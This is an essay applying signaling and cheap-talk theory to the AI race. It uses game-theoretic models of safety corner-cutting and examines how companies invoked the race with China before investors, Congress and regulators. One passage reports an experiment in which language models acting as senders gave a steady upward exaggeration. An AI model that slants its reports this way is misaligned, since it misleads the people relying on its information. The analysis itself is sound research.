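# Cheap Talk and Costly Signals in Reading the AI Race

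## What an indicator of an AI race is meant to measure

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states try to reach some level of artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Outsiders such as investors, journalists, researchers and governments cannot see directly how hard a developer is racing, so they rely on indicators. An indicator is any statement or action they can observe, such as a claim about rivals, capital spending, hiring, the number of weeks a developer gives to safety testing, or a decision to hold a model back. Signaling theory, a part of game theory, studies this kind of inference, in which one party knows something about itself and another has to work it out from what the first says and does.

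Suppose that within one month a company raises its AI budget by a third, tells a Senate committee that it must beat a rival, and publishes a call for caution. An observer could not tell from these actions alone whether the company is racing. It might raise its budget to beat the rival, or because its customers want more computing than it can supply. The remark about the rival would help any company that wants lighter regulation, whether or not the rival worries it. And a company can sincerely call for caution but keep going at full speed because its competitors have not slowed down. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favor a pause if every competitor paused as well. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable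 agreement would be very hard to get.

### Three uses of the word "racing"

People use "racing" to mean different things, often a large effort. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applied roughly this test to armed forces and concluded that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race. But the size of an effort is weak evidence of rivalry, since a monopolist with a promising product might also spend a great deal. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes a related complaint that people conclude developers are racing because they go fast and say they are racing. Her test is whether going fast is good for the developer, even from a selfish point of view. That is a separate question again, because a developer can give up safety in the mistaken belief that going fast will benefit it.

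A second meaning is effort that responds to a rival. A company that builds a data center because its competitor built one is racing in this sense, and so is a supermarket that matches a nearby store's prices. Most competition is like this, and it need not affect safety.

The third meaning is the safety an actor gives up because a rival might otherwise get ahead. This loss of safety is what makes an AI race worth worrying about, so race intensity here means how much safety is given up for that reason. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 conference paper, already listed corner-cutting on safety and governance among the dangers of both race talk and an actual race. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, came close to openly accepting this trade-off when he ordered AI into military systems. He called military AI a race and said, as Lawfare reports, that "the risks of not moving fast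 enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Race intensity covers only the danger that a rival adds. A developer with no competitor might still skip a test out of impatience or to save money, but its race intensity would be zero. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms deciding when to stop advancing a technology that might destroy them both. They prove that the firms always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and some of the danger would exist without a rival.

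It also matters who is racing whom. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a model of competing firms by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is about the United States and China, where the fear is that one country could come to dominate the world. Public debate conflates the two races. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, used the race with China as a reason not to burden American AI developers, in a statement that Lawfare quotes. But an American company could be cutting its safety work because it fears another American company, without considering China at all, and evidence of that would not show how hard either government is racing.

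### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race as a simple game in which teams compete by giving up safety. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in a disaster for everybody.

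A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of *e* = 0.4, at which losing to a rival is 40% as bad as a disaster. In the paper, the winner's expected payoff is *s* and a loser's is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *s* is the winner's safety.

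Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. The leader picks some safety level *s*. The follower can stay behind, in which case it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Or it can overtake. Since it starts Δ behind, it has to set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and having won it gets a payoff of just under *s* − Δ. The follower is indifferent between the two when

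*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *es* = Δ, and so *s* = Δ / *e*.

The leader sets its level of precaution at its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1 when the lead is at least as large as the enmity. If it took more precautions, the follower would gain by overtaking it, while with fewer it would still win but run an unnecessarily high risk of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues state the same formula, reasoning that at this safety level the gain from winning does not compensate the second team for the extra risk. They do not give the follower's own safety level. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the formula as a limiting case of a more general model and shows that the follower chooses (1 − *e*) times the leader's safety level. When the leader's safety level is below the ceiling, this makes the two teams'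 scores equal. The model lets the leader win the tie, but the leader would lose first place by adding any precaution.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower gets 0.2 whether it stays behind (0.5 × 0.4) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, though neither team has become more capable. A team with no rival would choose *s* = 1, because its payoff would be *s*. The leader's race intensity in this model is therefore 1 − *s*, which is 0.6 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

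These results are for one particular lead. Armstrong and colleagues also average over all the leads that could arise when each team's capability is drawn at random. If the draws are uniform between 0 and 1, their formula gives two teams a chance of disaster of about 67% with enmity of 1 and about 42% with enmity of 0.5.

In the model, spending matters only through its effect on capability. The table starts from the first worked case and adds 0.1 to a team's capability to represent a hypothetical new data center.

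| Change | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both teams build | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Only the leader builds | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Only the follower builds | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Nobody builds, enmity doubles | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Race intensity rises in one of the three building cases, stays the same in another and falls in the third, though a newspaper would probably report all three as escalations. It rises just as much in the last row, where there is no construction.

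To judge how intense a race is, an observer needs to know the lead and the enmity, and both are hard to observe. Enmity is a preference and doesn't appear in financial accounts. The lead depends partly on models that companies have built but not released. In any case, each side acts on the lead it believes exists. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the supposed missile gap between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviets to have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This was mainly a race to build more missiles, so it is better evidence that a false belief about the lead can increase effort than that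 it reduces safety.

The formula is also probably more exact than a real race would be. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the state with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model, the chance that a state with score *k* wins is exp(*mk*) divided by the sum of that term for both states, where *m* measures how decisive a small edge is. A state with an edge of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time at *m* = 1 and about 99% of the time at *m* = 50. When *m* is low, cutting corners helps little and states mostly keep their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap makes the race more dangerous if enmity is high, the opposite of what Δ / *e* would suggest.

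Another difficulty is that the original game has only one move. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while watching each other. They find that at intermediate levels of risk, all-out racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria under the same profits and dangers. If that is right, even a perfect measurement of profits and risk would sometimes not show whether the firms are racing or holding back.

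There is a little evidence on how people behave in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose each round between a Safe move of one step and an Unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also gave a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's chance of a setback at the end. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general risk preference did not predict their choices. In analyses the researchers call exploratory, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round. Falling behind also seemed to make Unsafe moves more likely, though that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions.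 The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model hits everyone. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people drop precautions in response to a rival, but much less to any particular formula.

### Indicators as evidence

In the vocabulary of signaling theory, the company with the bigger budget is the sender and the observer is the receiver. The sender's type is the hidden characteristic that the receiver wants to learn, here whether the company is racing. (Race intensity is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no type is a simplification, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

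How much the receiver should learn from an observation depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the actor is racing divided by its probability if the actor is not. The receiver multiplies the prior odds that the actor is racing by this ratio. If the odds that a company is racing are 1 to 3, and it does something that a racing company is twice as likely to do as one that isn't racing, the odds become 2 to 3, and the probability rises from 25% to 40%.

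An observation can fit the idea of a race and still be weak evidence of one, because companies that are not racing may produce it almost as often. Suppose that 90% of racing companies would tell senators that they must beat a rival, and 85% of other companies would say the same. The ratio is then about 1.06, and hearing the statement raises the probability that a company is racing only from 25% to 26%. The company's three acts in one month may also be weaker evidence together than they seem, since a receiver can multiply their ratios only if, for a sender of a given type, each act is no more or less likely once the others have occurred. A remark about a rival and a call for caution that come out of the same lobbying campaign fail that condition. A ratio usually differs from 1 because one type would lose more than the other by making the statement or taking the action, and this difference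 is what separates costly signals from cheap talk.

Estimates of race intensity inform the choice between two strategies for dealing with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A prevention strategy tries to stop or delay its development through agreements or regulation, while an alignment strategy accepts that somebody will build it and works to make it safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a game-theoretic paper from 2026, puts both strategies on a single scale, where *s* = 1 is a moratorium and any lower value is a race. It assigns 0.85 to a country that races. This scale would count a country as racing even if it pressed ahead carefully and for its own reasons, so a value of *s* below 1 does not by itself measure race intensity.

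## When statements that cost nothing carry information

*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell 1987) describes cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". A chief executive's remark that the company must beat a rival usually meets all three conditions. The remark costs nothing to make, the company can still slow down the next day, and no outsider can check how much the rival matters to its decisions. An audited revenue figure is different, because an auditor has checked it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate branch of theory for verifiable information, in which a sender can withhold facts but can't lie about them.

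Cheap talk can carry information, even though a liar could say the same words just as easily. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call the common conclusion that it must be empty a verbal confusion. The words have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, but the listener acts on them, and the action affects the speaker. If a false belief would lead the listener to do something the speaker also dislikes, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth.

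In their example, an employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and a candidate called Sally knows her own ability. Suppose Sally would be bored in the undemanding job if her ability is high, and overwhelmed in the demanding job if it is low. She then tells the employer the truth, and the employer believes her. Now suppose the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability. Both types of Sally then claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing. Economists say that the types separate when they behave differently and pool when they behave alike. The claim "my ability is high" is free in both situations, but it is informative only if what Sally wants the employer to believe depends on her actual ability.

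Field evidence suggests that costless signals can carry information. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) studied millions of online bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. Typing a round number costs nothing in itself. Buyers seem to take it as a sign that the seller would accept less money for a quick sale, and a seller who cares mostly about the price has no reason to copy it.

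Talk can fail even when nobody has a reason to lie. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender may as well speak at random, and then the receiver is right to ignore the messages. Theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its behavior alone. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, but Farrell and Rabin find it absurd in cases like Sally's first, where the two sides share a language and want the same thing. They think people start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

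### How much a biased sender can convey

Most senders have interests somewhere between full agreement and complete conflict with the receiver's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this case. The sender sees a state between 0 and 1 and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to equal the state, but the sender wants it to exceed the state by a bias *b*. For instance, the state could be the intensity of the AI race, and the action could be how much support a government gives its AI industry. The sender could be an industry group that knows the intensity and wants somewhat more support than that intensity warrants.

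The group can't report exact numbers credibly. If the government took them at face value, a group that saw 0.50 would report 0.50 + *b*. If the government subtracted *b* from every report, the group would add 2*b*. Some information can still get through because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, a message need not have a precise meaning. If the government recognizes only a few broad messages, moving up to the next one may exaggerate by more than the group would like.

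The arithmetic is simplest when all states are equally likely and each side's loss is the squared distance between the action and what it wanted. Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the formulas for this case. Each message tells the receiver which interval the state lies in, and the receiver responds with the midpoint. Take two neighboring intervals that meet at *t*, with length *L* below *t* and *M* above it. Their midpoints are *t* − *L*/2 and *t* + *M*/2. A sender whose state is exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred action, *t* + *b*, has to be halfway between the midpoints:

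*t* + *b* = *t* + (*M* − *L*)/4, which gives *M* = *L* + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it, and together the intervals have to fill the scale from 0 to 1. With *b* = 0.05, the difference is 0.2. Three intervals of lengths *L*, *L* + 0.2 and *L* + 0.4 add up to 1 if *L* = 0.133. Four intervals would need a negative *L*, so there can be at most three messages.

| Message | States it covers | Width | Receiver's action |
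|---|---|---|---|
| "The race is mild" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "The race is moderate" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| "The race is intense" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

A group that sees 0.45 wants an action of 0.50. If it truthfully says "moderate", it gets 0.30, which is 0.20 too low. If it says "intense", it gets 0.733, which is 0.233 too high. So it tells the truth, even though it would exaggerate slightly if it could.

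When a sender gains by exaggerating, "the race is intense" is the least precise message, because it covers an interval four times as wide as "the race is mild" does. This sender would use the same words for both worked cases in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which had race intensities of 0.6 and 0.8. When a sender gains by understating, such as a developer that wants to avoid safety rules, the pattern reverses and "the race is mild" becomes the vague message.

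As the bias grows, the sender can use fewer distinct messages: at most seven at *b* = 0.01, four at *b* = 0.04, and two at *b* = 0.12, where the higher message covers everything from 0.26 to 1. Two intervals, of lengths *L* and *L* + 4*b*, fit only if 2*L* + 4*b* = 1 has a solution with *L* above zero. This requires *b* < 0.25, so a sender with a bias of 0.25 or more conveys nothing.

The limited vocabulary also hurts the sender. With *b* = 0.05 and three messages, the receiver's average squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it hears nothing. The sender's average loss is 0.018, but it would be only 0.0025 if the sender always revealed the exact state and the receiver believed it. The sender would like to commit to honesty in advance, but it cannot do so through cheap talk.

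This calculation assumes that the receiver knows *b*, which an observer of the AI industry can only guess. It also assumes a sender who lies whenever it is advantageous. Hasani Balyani and colleagues report that laboratory subjects convey less as interests diverge, as the theory predicts, but often more than the most informative equilibrium allows. They ran the same game with four language models as senders, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the messages carried 1.8 to 4.2 times as much information as that equilibrium. The models mostly gave nearly exact numbers with a steady upward exaggeration, which a receiver who knew about it could subtract. Executives with billions of dollars at stake may behave more like the theory's sender than laboratory subjects do.

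### Which claims a listener can believe

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender describes a fact, but many statements about a race concern the speaker's plans. Farrell and Rabin give two tests for such statements. A statement is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. It is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to carry out the plan once the listener believes it.

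Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a poor one. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they meet at a good restaurant, and Susan gets nothing if she goes to a good one alone. When she says, "I'm off to Eatery 2," the statement is self-signaling, because she would send Roberto there only if she were going herself. It is also self-committing, because she wants to be where he expects her. Roberto can therefore believe her, even though she gives up nothing by saying it.

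In his 1987 paper, Farrell considered firms that might enter a market with room for only one of them. Each firm wants to avoid a costly clash but would rather be the one that enters. He showed that talk helps the firms coordinate, but it can't coordinate them completely if their interests conflict even slightly.

A promise of mutual restraint can be self-committing without being self-signaling. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a hunting game from Robert Aumann. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between stag and rabbits. Both get 9 if they both hunt stag, and 7 if they both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. Artemis's statement "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 from stag and only 8 from rabbits. But it isn't self-signaling, because even if Artemis plans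 to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, since she then gets 8 instead of 7.

Aumann concluded that the statement is not credible. Farrell and Rabin find his argument forceful but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal. They note that antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices with each other, and that experiments generally support that caution. AI developers may be in a similar position if, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and mutual restraint can both be equilibria. A developer that says it will slow down if its rivals do may mean it, but it would also gain from saying so if it planned to keep racing.

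A promise fails both tests if the speaker will not keep it even when the listener believes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by choosing low effort whatever the other does, so the promise "I will put in high effort" carries no information. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for a model of conflict in which every type of sender, including the hostile one, benefits more as the listener cooperates more. In that model, no finite number of rounds of free private talk conveys any information.

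A speaker who wants to cause alarm whatever the truth may still say something useful about a different question. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller can't credibly praise both, but can credibly say which is better, since it earns the same from either. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a lobbyist who always calls the race intense might be believable about which of two rivals is closer, if both answers serve the lobbyist equally well. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because even a slight preference for one answer could determine what the speaker says.

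### Claims that two audiences hear at once

A company's statement about the AI race may reach investors and regulators on the same day. Suppose investors give the company more money if they think the race is intense, and regulators impose stricter rules if they think the same. The company would like investors to believe the race is intense and regulators to believe it is mild, whatever the truth. Neither audience would therefore have reason to believe a statement made to it alone.

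Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show that the same company may be credible in public. The company's gain from each audience is how much better off it is if that audience believes the truth instead of the opposite. The gain is negative if the company would rather mislead that audience. An honest public claim is possible if the two gains add up to at least zero both when the race is intense and when it is mild. The table shows three invented cases, with the gain from investors first.

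| Case | Gain from truth if the race is intense | Gain from truth if it is mild | Can a public claim inform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audiences discipline each other | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 + 3 = 2 | Yes |
| Regulators spoil honest talk to investors | 2 − 4 = −2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | No |
| The company's stakes do not depend on the truth | 3 − 1 = 2 | −3 + 1 = −2 | No |

In the top row, the company cares more about money in an intense race and more about light regulation in a mild one. It tells the truth in both situations, because a lie would gain 1 with one audience and lose 3 with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and suggest a firm that faces both bond-raters and a union as a possible example. The firm wants a high credit rating and low wage demands, which tempt it to lie in opposite directions.

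The middle row shows what the paper calls subversion. The company would be honest with investors in private, but in public it calls every race mild to keep regulators away, so neither audience learns anything. In the bottom row, the company's interests with the two audiences are as opposed as in the top row, but it calls every race intense because investors always matter more to it. Opposed interests therefore make a public statement informative only if the balance between them changes with how intense the race actually is.

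The effect can also be large in Crawford and Sobel's model, which *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends to several receivers. Suppose the company has a bias of 0.35 towards investors and −0.25 towards regulators, both too large for any private message to be credible. If it cares equally about the two audiences and its losses are squared distances, in public it behaves like a sender with the average bias, 0.05. That is the bias in the worked example, so its public statements could convey three levels of race intensity.

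This discipline works only if both audiences hear the same claim. A company can escape it by telling investors in one meeting that the race is fierce and regulators in another that the market is calm. Farrell and Gibbons also find that a sender may prefer to reveal nothing. A boss who wants to keep two candidates for one promotion may say nothing about their chances, because an honest answer would lead one of them to leave. They suggest that such a sender might refuse to speak in public but be willing to make meaningless statements in private.

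Public talk isn't always better than private talk. *Going Public* (2026) proves that, in a model of collective decisions, public messages can achieve every outcome that private ones can, but subversion is a counterexample for cheap talk in general.

### Statements against interest

A claim is more informative when the speaker would have gained by saying the opposite. In the earlier example, companies told senators that they must beat a rival, and hearing this barely changed the probability of a race. But 10% of racing companies and 15% of the others would not make that claim, a likelihood ratio of 2/3. If a company has the chance to make the claim and doesn't, the probability falls from 25% to about 18%. The omission is stronger evidence than the claim because companies rarely pass up the chance.

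The same idea helps choose among the equilibria in Crawford and Sobel's model. When *b* = 0.05, the model has equilibria with three messages, with two, and with no meaningful messages, and it doesn't alone determine which will occur. Wolitzky describes a test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, based on whether a sender in state 0 would want to reveal that the state is 0. Revealing this seems credible because the sender is known to want to exaggerate.

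With two messages, the lower one covers states from 0 to 0.4 and leads to an action of 0.2. A sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.05, so it would rather reveal its state and get an action of 0, which misses by 0.05 instead of 0.15. With three messages, the lowest one leads to an action of 0.067, which is closer to 0.05 than 0 is, so the sender in state 0 has no reason to reveal its state. In this version of the model, only the equilibrium with the most messages passes the test.

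In practice, it is hard to know what the speaker's interest is. Saying "We are behind our rival" may hurt a company with investors but help it when it asks for a subsidy. A company's warning that its technology is dangerous could put off customers, but it also implies that the technology is powerful. And if listeners trust people who admit small faults, a speaker may admit one to make a larger claim more credible, in which case the admission is not against the speaker's interest.

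It may help to compare speakers with opposite biases. If a developer that gains from talk of a race and a critic who gains from denying one both say that the race is mild, the developer is speaking against its interest. Wolitzky shows that a receiver can get two informed senders to reveal everything by responding to any disagreement with an action that both dislike. But he notes that this doesn't seem very robust. In the one-dimensional model with large biases, it fails once each sender has a small chance of observing the wrong state.

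### Repetition and reputation

A sender who will speak again has something to lose by lying. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reliable track records, reputation and repeated interaction among the sources of credibility. The literature on this goes back to a 1985 paper by Sobel. By contrast, the impossibility result in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* applies to messages that leave no public record.

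Suppose an exaggeration would gain a company 5 today but end its credibility, which is worth 1 in every later year. If the company values each year at 90% of the one before, its future credibility is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9, so it tells the truth. At 80%, the total is only 4, so it exaggerates.

Reputation probably works badly for claims about an AI race. A listener can punish a lie only after discovering it, and race intensity depends on what a company would have done without its rival, which nobody observes. Companies may also expect the race to end. If the company that discounts at 90% thinks the race will be decided within three years and its credibility will be worthless afterwards, that credibility is worth about 2.4 today, and the company gains by exaggerating. A company that sincerely believes superintelligence is near has less reason to protect its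 reputation than one that expects decades of ordinary business.

Concern for reputation can also make honest experts vaguer. Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999), in *Professional Advice*, model advisers who want to appear well informed to people who compare their advice with what happens. Even in the most informative equilibrium, an adviser sends at most two different messages, which convey the direction of the adviser's information but not its strength. An analyst in this position could credibly report that the race is intensifying or easing, but not by how much.

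## Claims of an AI race made to investors, recruits and governments

To judge how much an AI company is likely to exaggerate, a listener has to know what the company would gain, which depends on the audience. Investors who believe in a race may supply capital to a business that is still losing money. Recruits may take a job, or accept long hours, because they think the next few years will matter a great deal. Governments can offer contracts, public funding and lighter regulation. Far more public evidence exists of claims made to governments, because hearings and lobbying leave records, while most pitches to investors and recruits are private.

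### Investors and recruits

Investors who expect the first company with very capable AI to take most of the market will pay for speed now and worry about profits later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for speed on national security grounds in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognize the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that he launched a hedge fund shortly afterwards. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers.

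Aschenbrenner therefore gains if other people believe him. But he also staked a business on his prediction and will suffer if the data center build-out stops, which is some evidence that he is sincere. The fund does well when companies build data centers, whatever their reason, so its returns are little evidence of whether China is racing or any developer is giving up safety.

There is less evidence of claims made to recruits. The closest example on record is a message to existing OpenAI staff, described in Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. In December 2025, after Google released its Gemini 3 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and an assistant called Pulse, and the ChatGPT teams were to hold daily calls.

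OpenAI delayed revenue by putting off advertising, so this was not just talk, and it is good evidence that the company was responding to a rival. But the memos, as reported, asked for a faster, more reliable and more personalized product, which a company could deliver without giving up any safety. A recruit who receives part of their salary in shares is also an investor, so a company may have two reasons to tell recruits that the race is close and that it can win.

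### How the race with China became an argument

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how the idea of a race with China was used in American technology policy from 2017 to 2025. One of the four set out much of its argument in the Transformer article, which draws on advertisements, policy submissions, congressional testimony, press reports and interviews with China specialists. The article traces who invoked the race, before which audience, and in support of what. The main finding is that technology companies used the idea to pursue export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

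In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defense circles quickly noticed. That same year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

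Altman took a greater risk than an executive who says in general terms that the company must beat a rival. He asserted a specific fact to people whose job is to find out such things, and a false claim could have lost him their trust. The official's conclusion, though, is one listener's opinion of Altman's purpose and does not show whether Altman believed what he said.

A year later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government.

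Scale AI and the software company Palantir, which both wanted military contracts, pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion during this period, and Scale won a deal worth $249 million in 2022. This sequence suggests that citing China may have helped the companies, but the Pentagon might have bought the same products anyway.

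In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Its officials seem to have believed the race was real. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who found them unusually blunt in private about keeping China from getting ahead. Officials have less reason to exaggerate in a background conversation than in a speech, though these officials were still talking to journalists.

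Lawmakers also picked up the claim from witnesses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 people, by sorting passages of one to six lines into themes. It also gives the industry's share as ten of sixteen participants, which is hard to reconcile with that total. Industry witnesses often said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are defending American values against foreign ones, and senators then adopted these ideas. For instance, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead", and Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building the values of its Communist Party into AI.

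Senators tended to drop the witnesses' caveats when repeating their claims. Altman said that OpenAI hoped to help cure cancer one day but that its current systems could not do so. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among the productive uses of AI without that caveat. If senators repeat executives' claims about rivals in the same way, an observer who treats a senator's statement as separate confirmation may be counting one claim twice.

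### Campaigns against regulation

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which Transformer describes as the first US proposal to require safety tests of powerful models before their release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. The group's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

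Andreessen Horowitz's argument against SB 1047 comes close to the definition of race intensity, since the firm wanted California to forgo a safety requirement because a rival might otherwise get ahead. But the argument is evidence of what the firm wanted lawmakers to do, not of how much testing any developer had dropped. A company that disliked the bill only because testing is expensive would have found the China argument just as useful.

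Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that a country must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race. Many of Abiri's examples come from comments that companies sent to the White House in March 2025 for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could weaken the economy and national security. Google also appealed to national security when it asked for a federal law that would override state laws on the most advanced models.

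By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. The proposals included faster construction of data centers, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI would presumably want looser copyright rules even if China had no AI industry. The company seems to have used the most persuasive argument available to support things it already wanted. The argument could still be right for some of the proposals, since a government that did face a race might well want data centers sooner.

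Companies and investors have also put money into elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Meta launched two. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched another, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who favor a "pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

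Spending a hundred million dollars on these campaigns costs more than giving a speech, but it mainly shows how much the donors value favorable rules. A company that wants lighter regulation for commercial reasons would pay as readily as one that fears China.

### One premise, opposite policies

People have used the race with China to defend opposing policies, most clearly on chip exports. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants tighter export controls and has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Nvidia, which designs the chips, calls such controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, similarly defined winning as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology.

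The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* blames poorly communicated export controls for driving other countries to replace American suppliers with local ones, and predicts that China will benefit. Phenomenal World (2025) gives a less flattering explanation for the turn towards exports, that American technology firms had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and began to look abroad.

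Each position suits the company that holds it, and someone who knew only what the company sells could have guessed it. Nvidia earns more if it can sell to China. Anthropic sells no chips, and export controls hamper Chinese competitors such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro model costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

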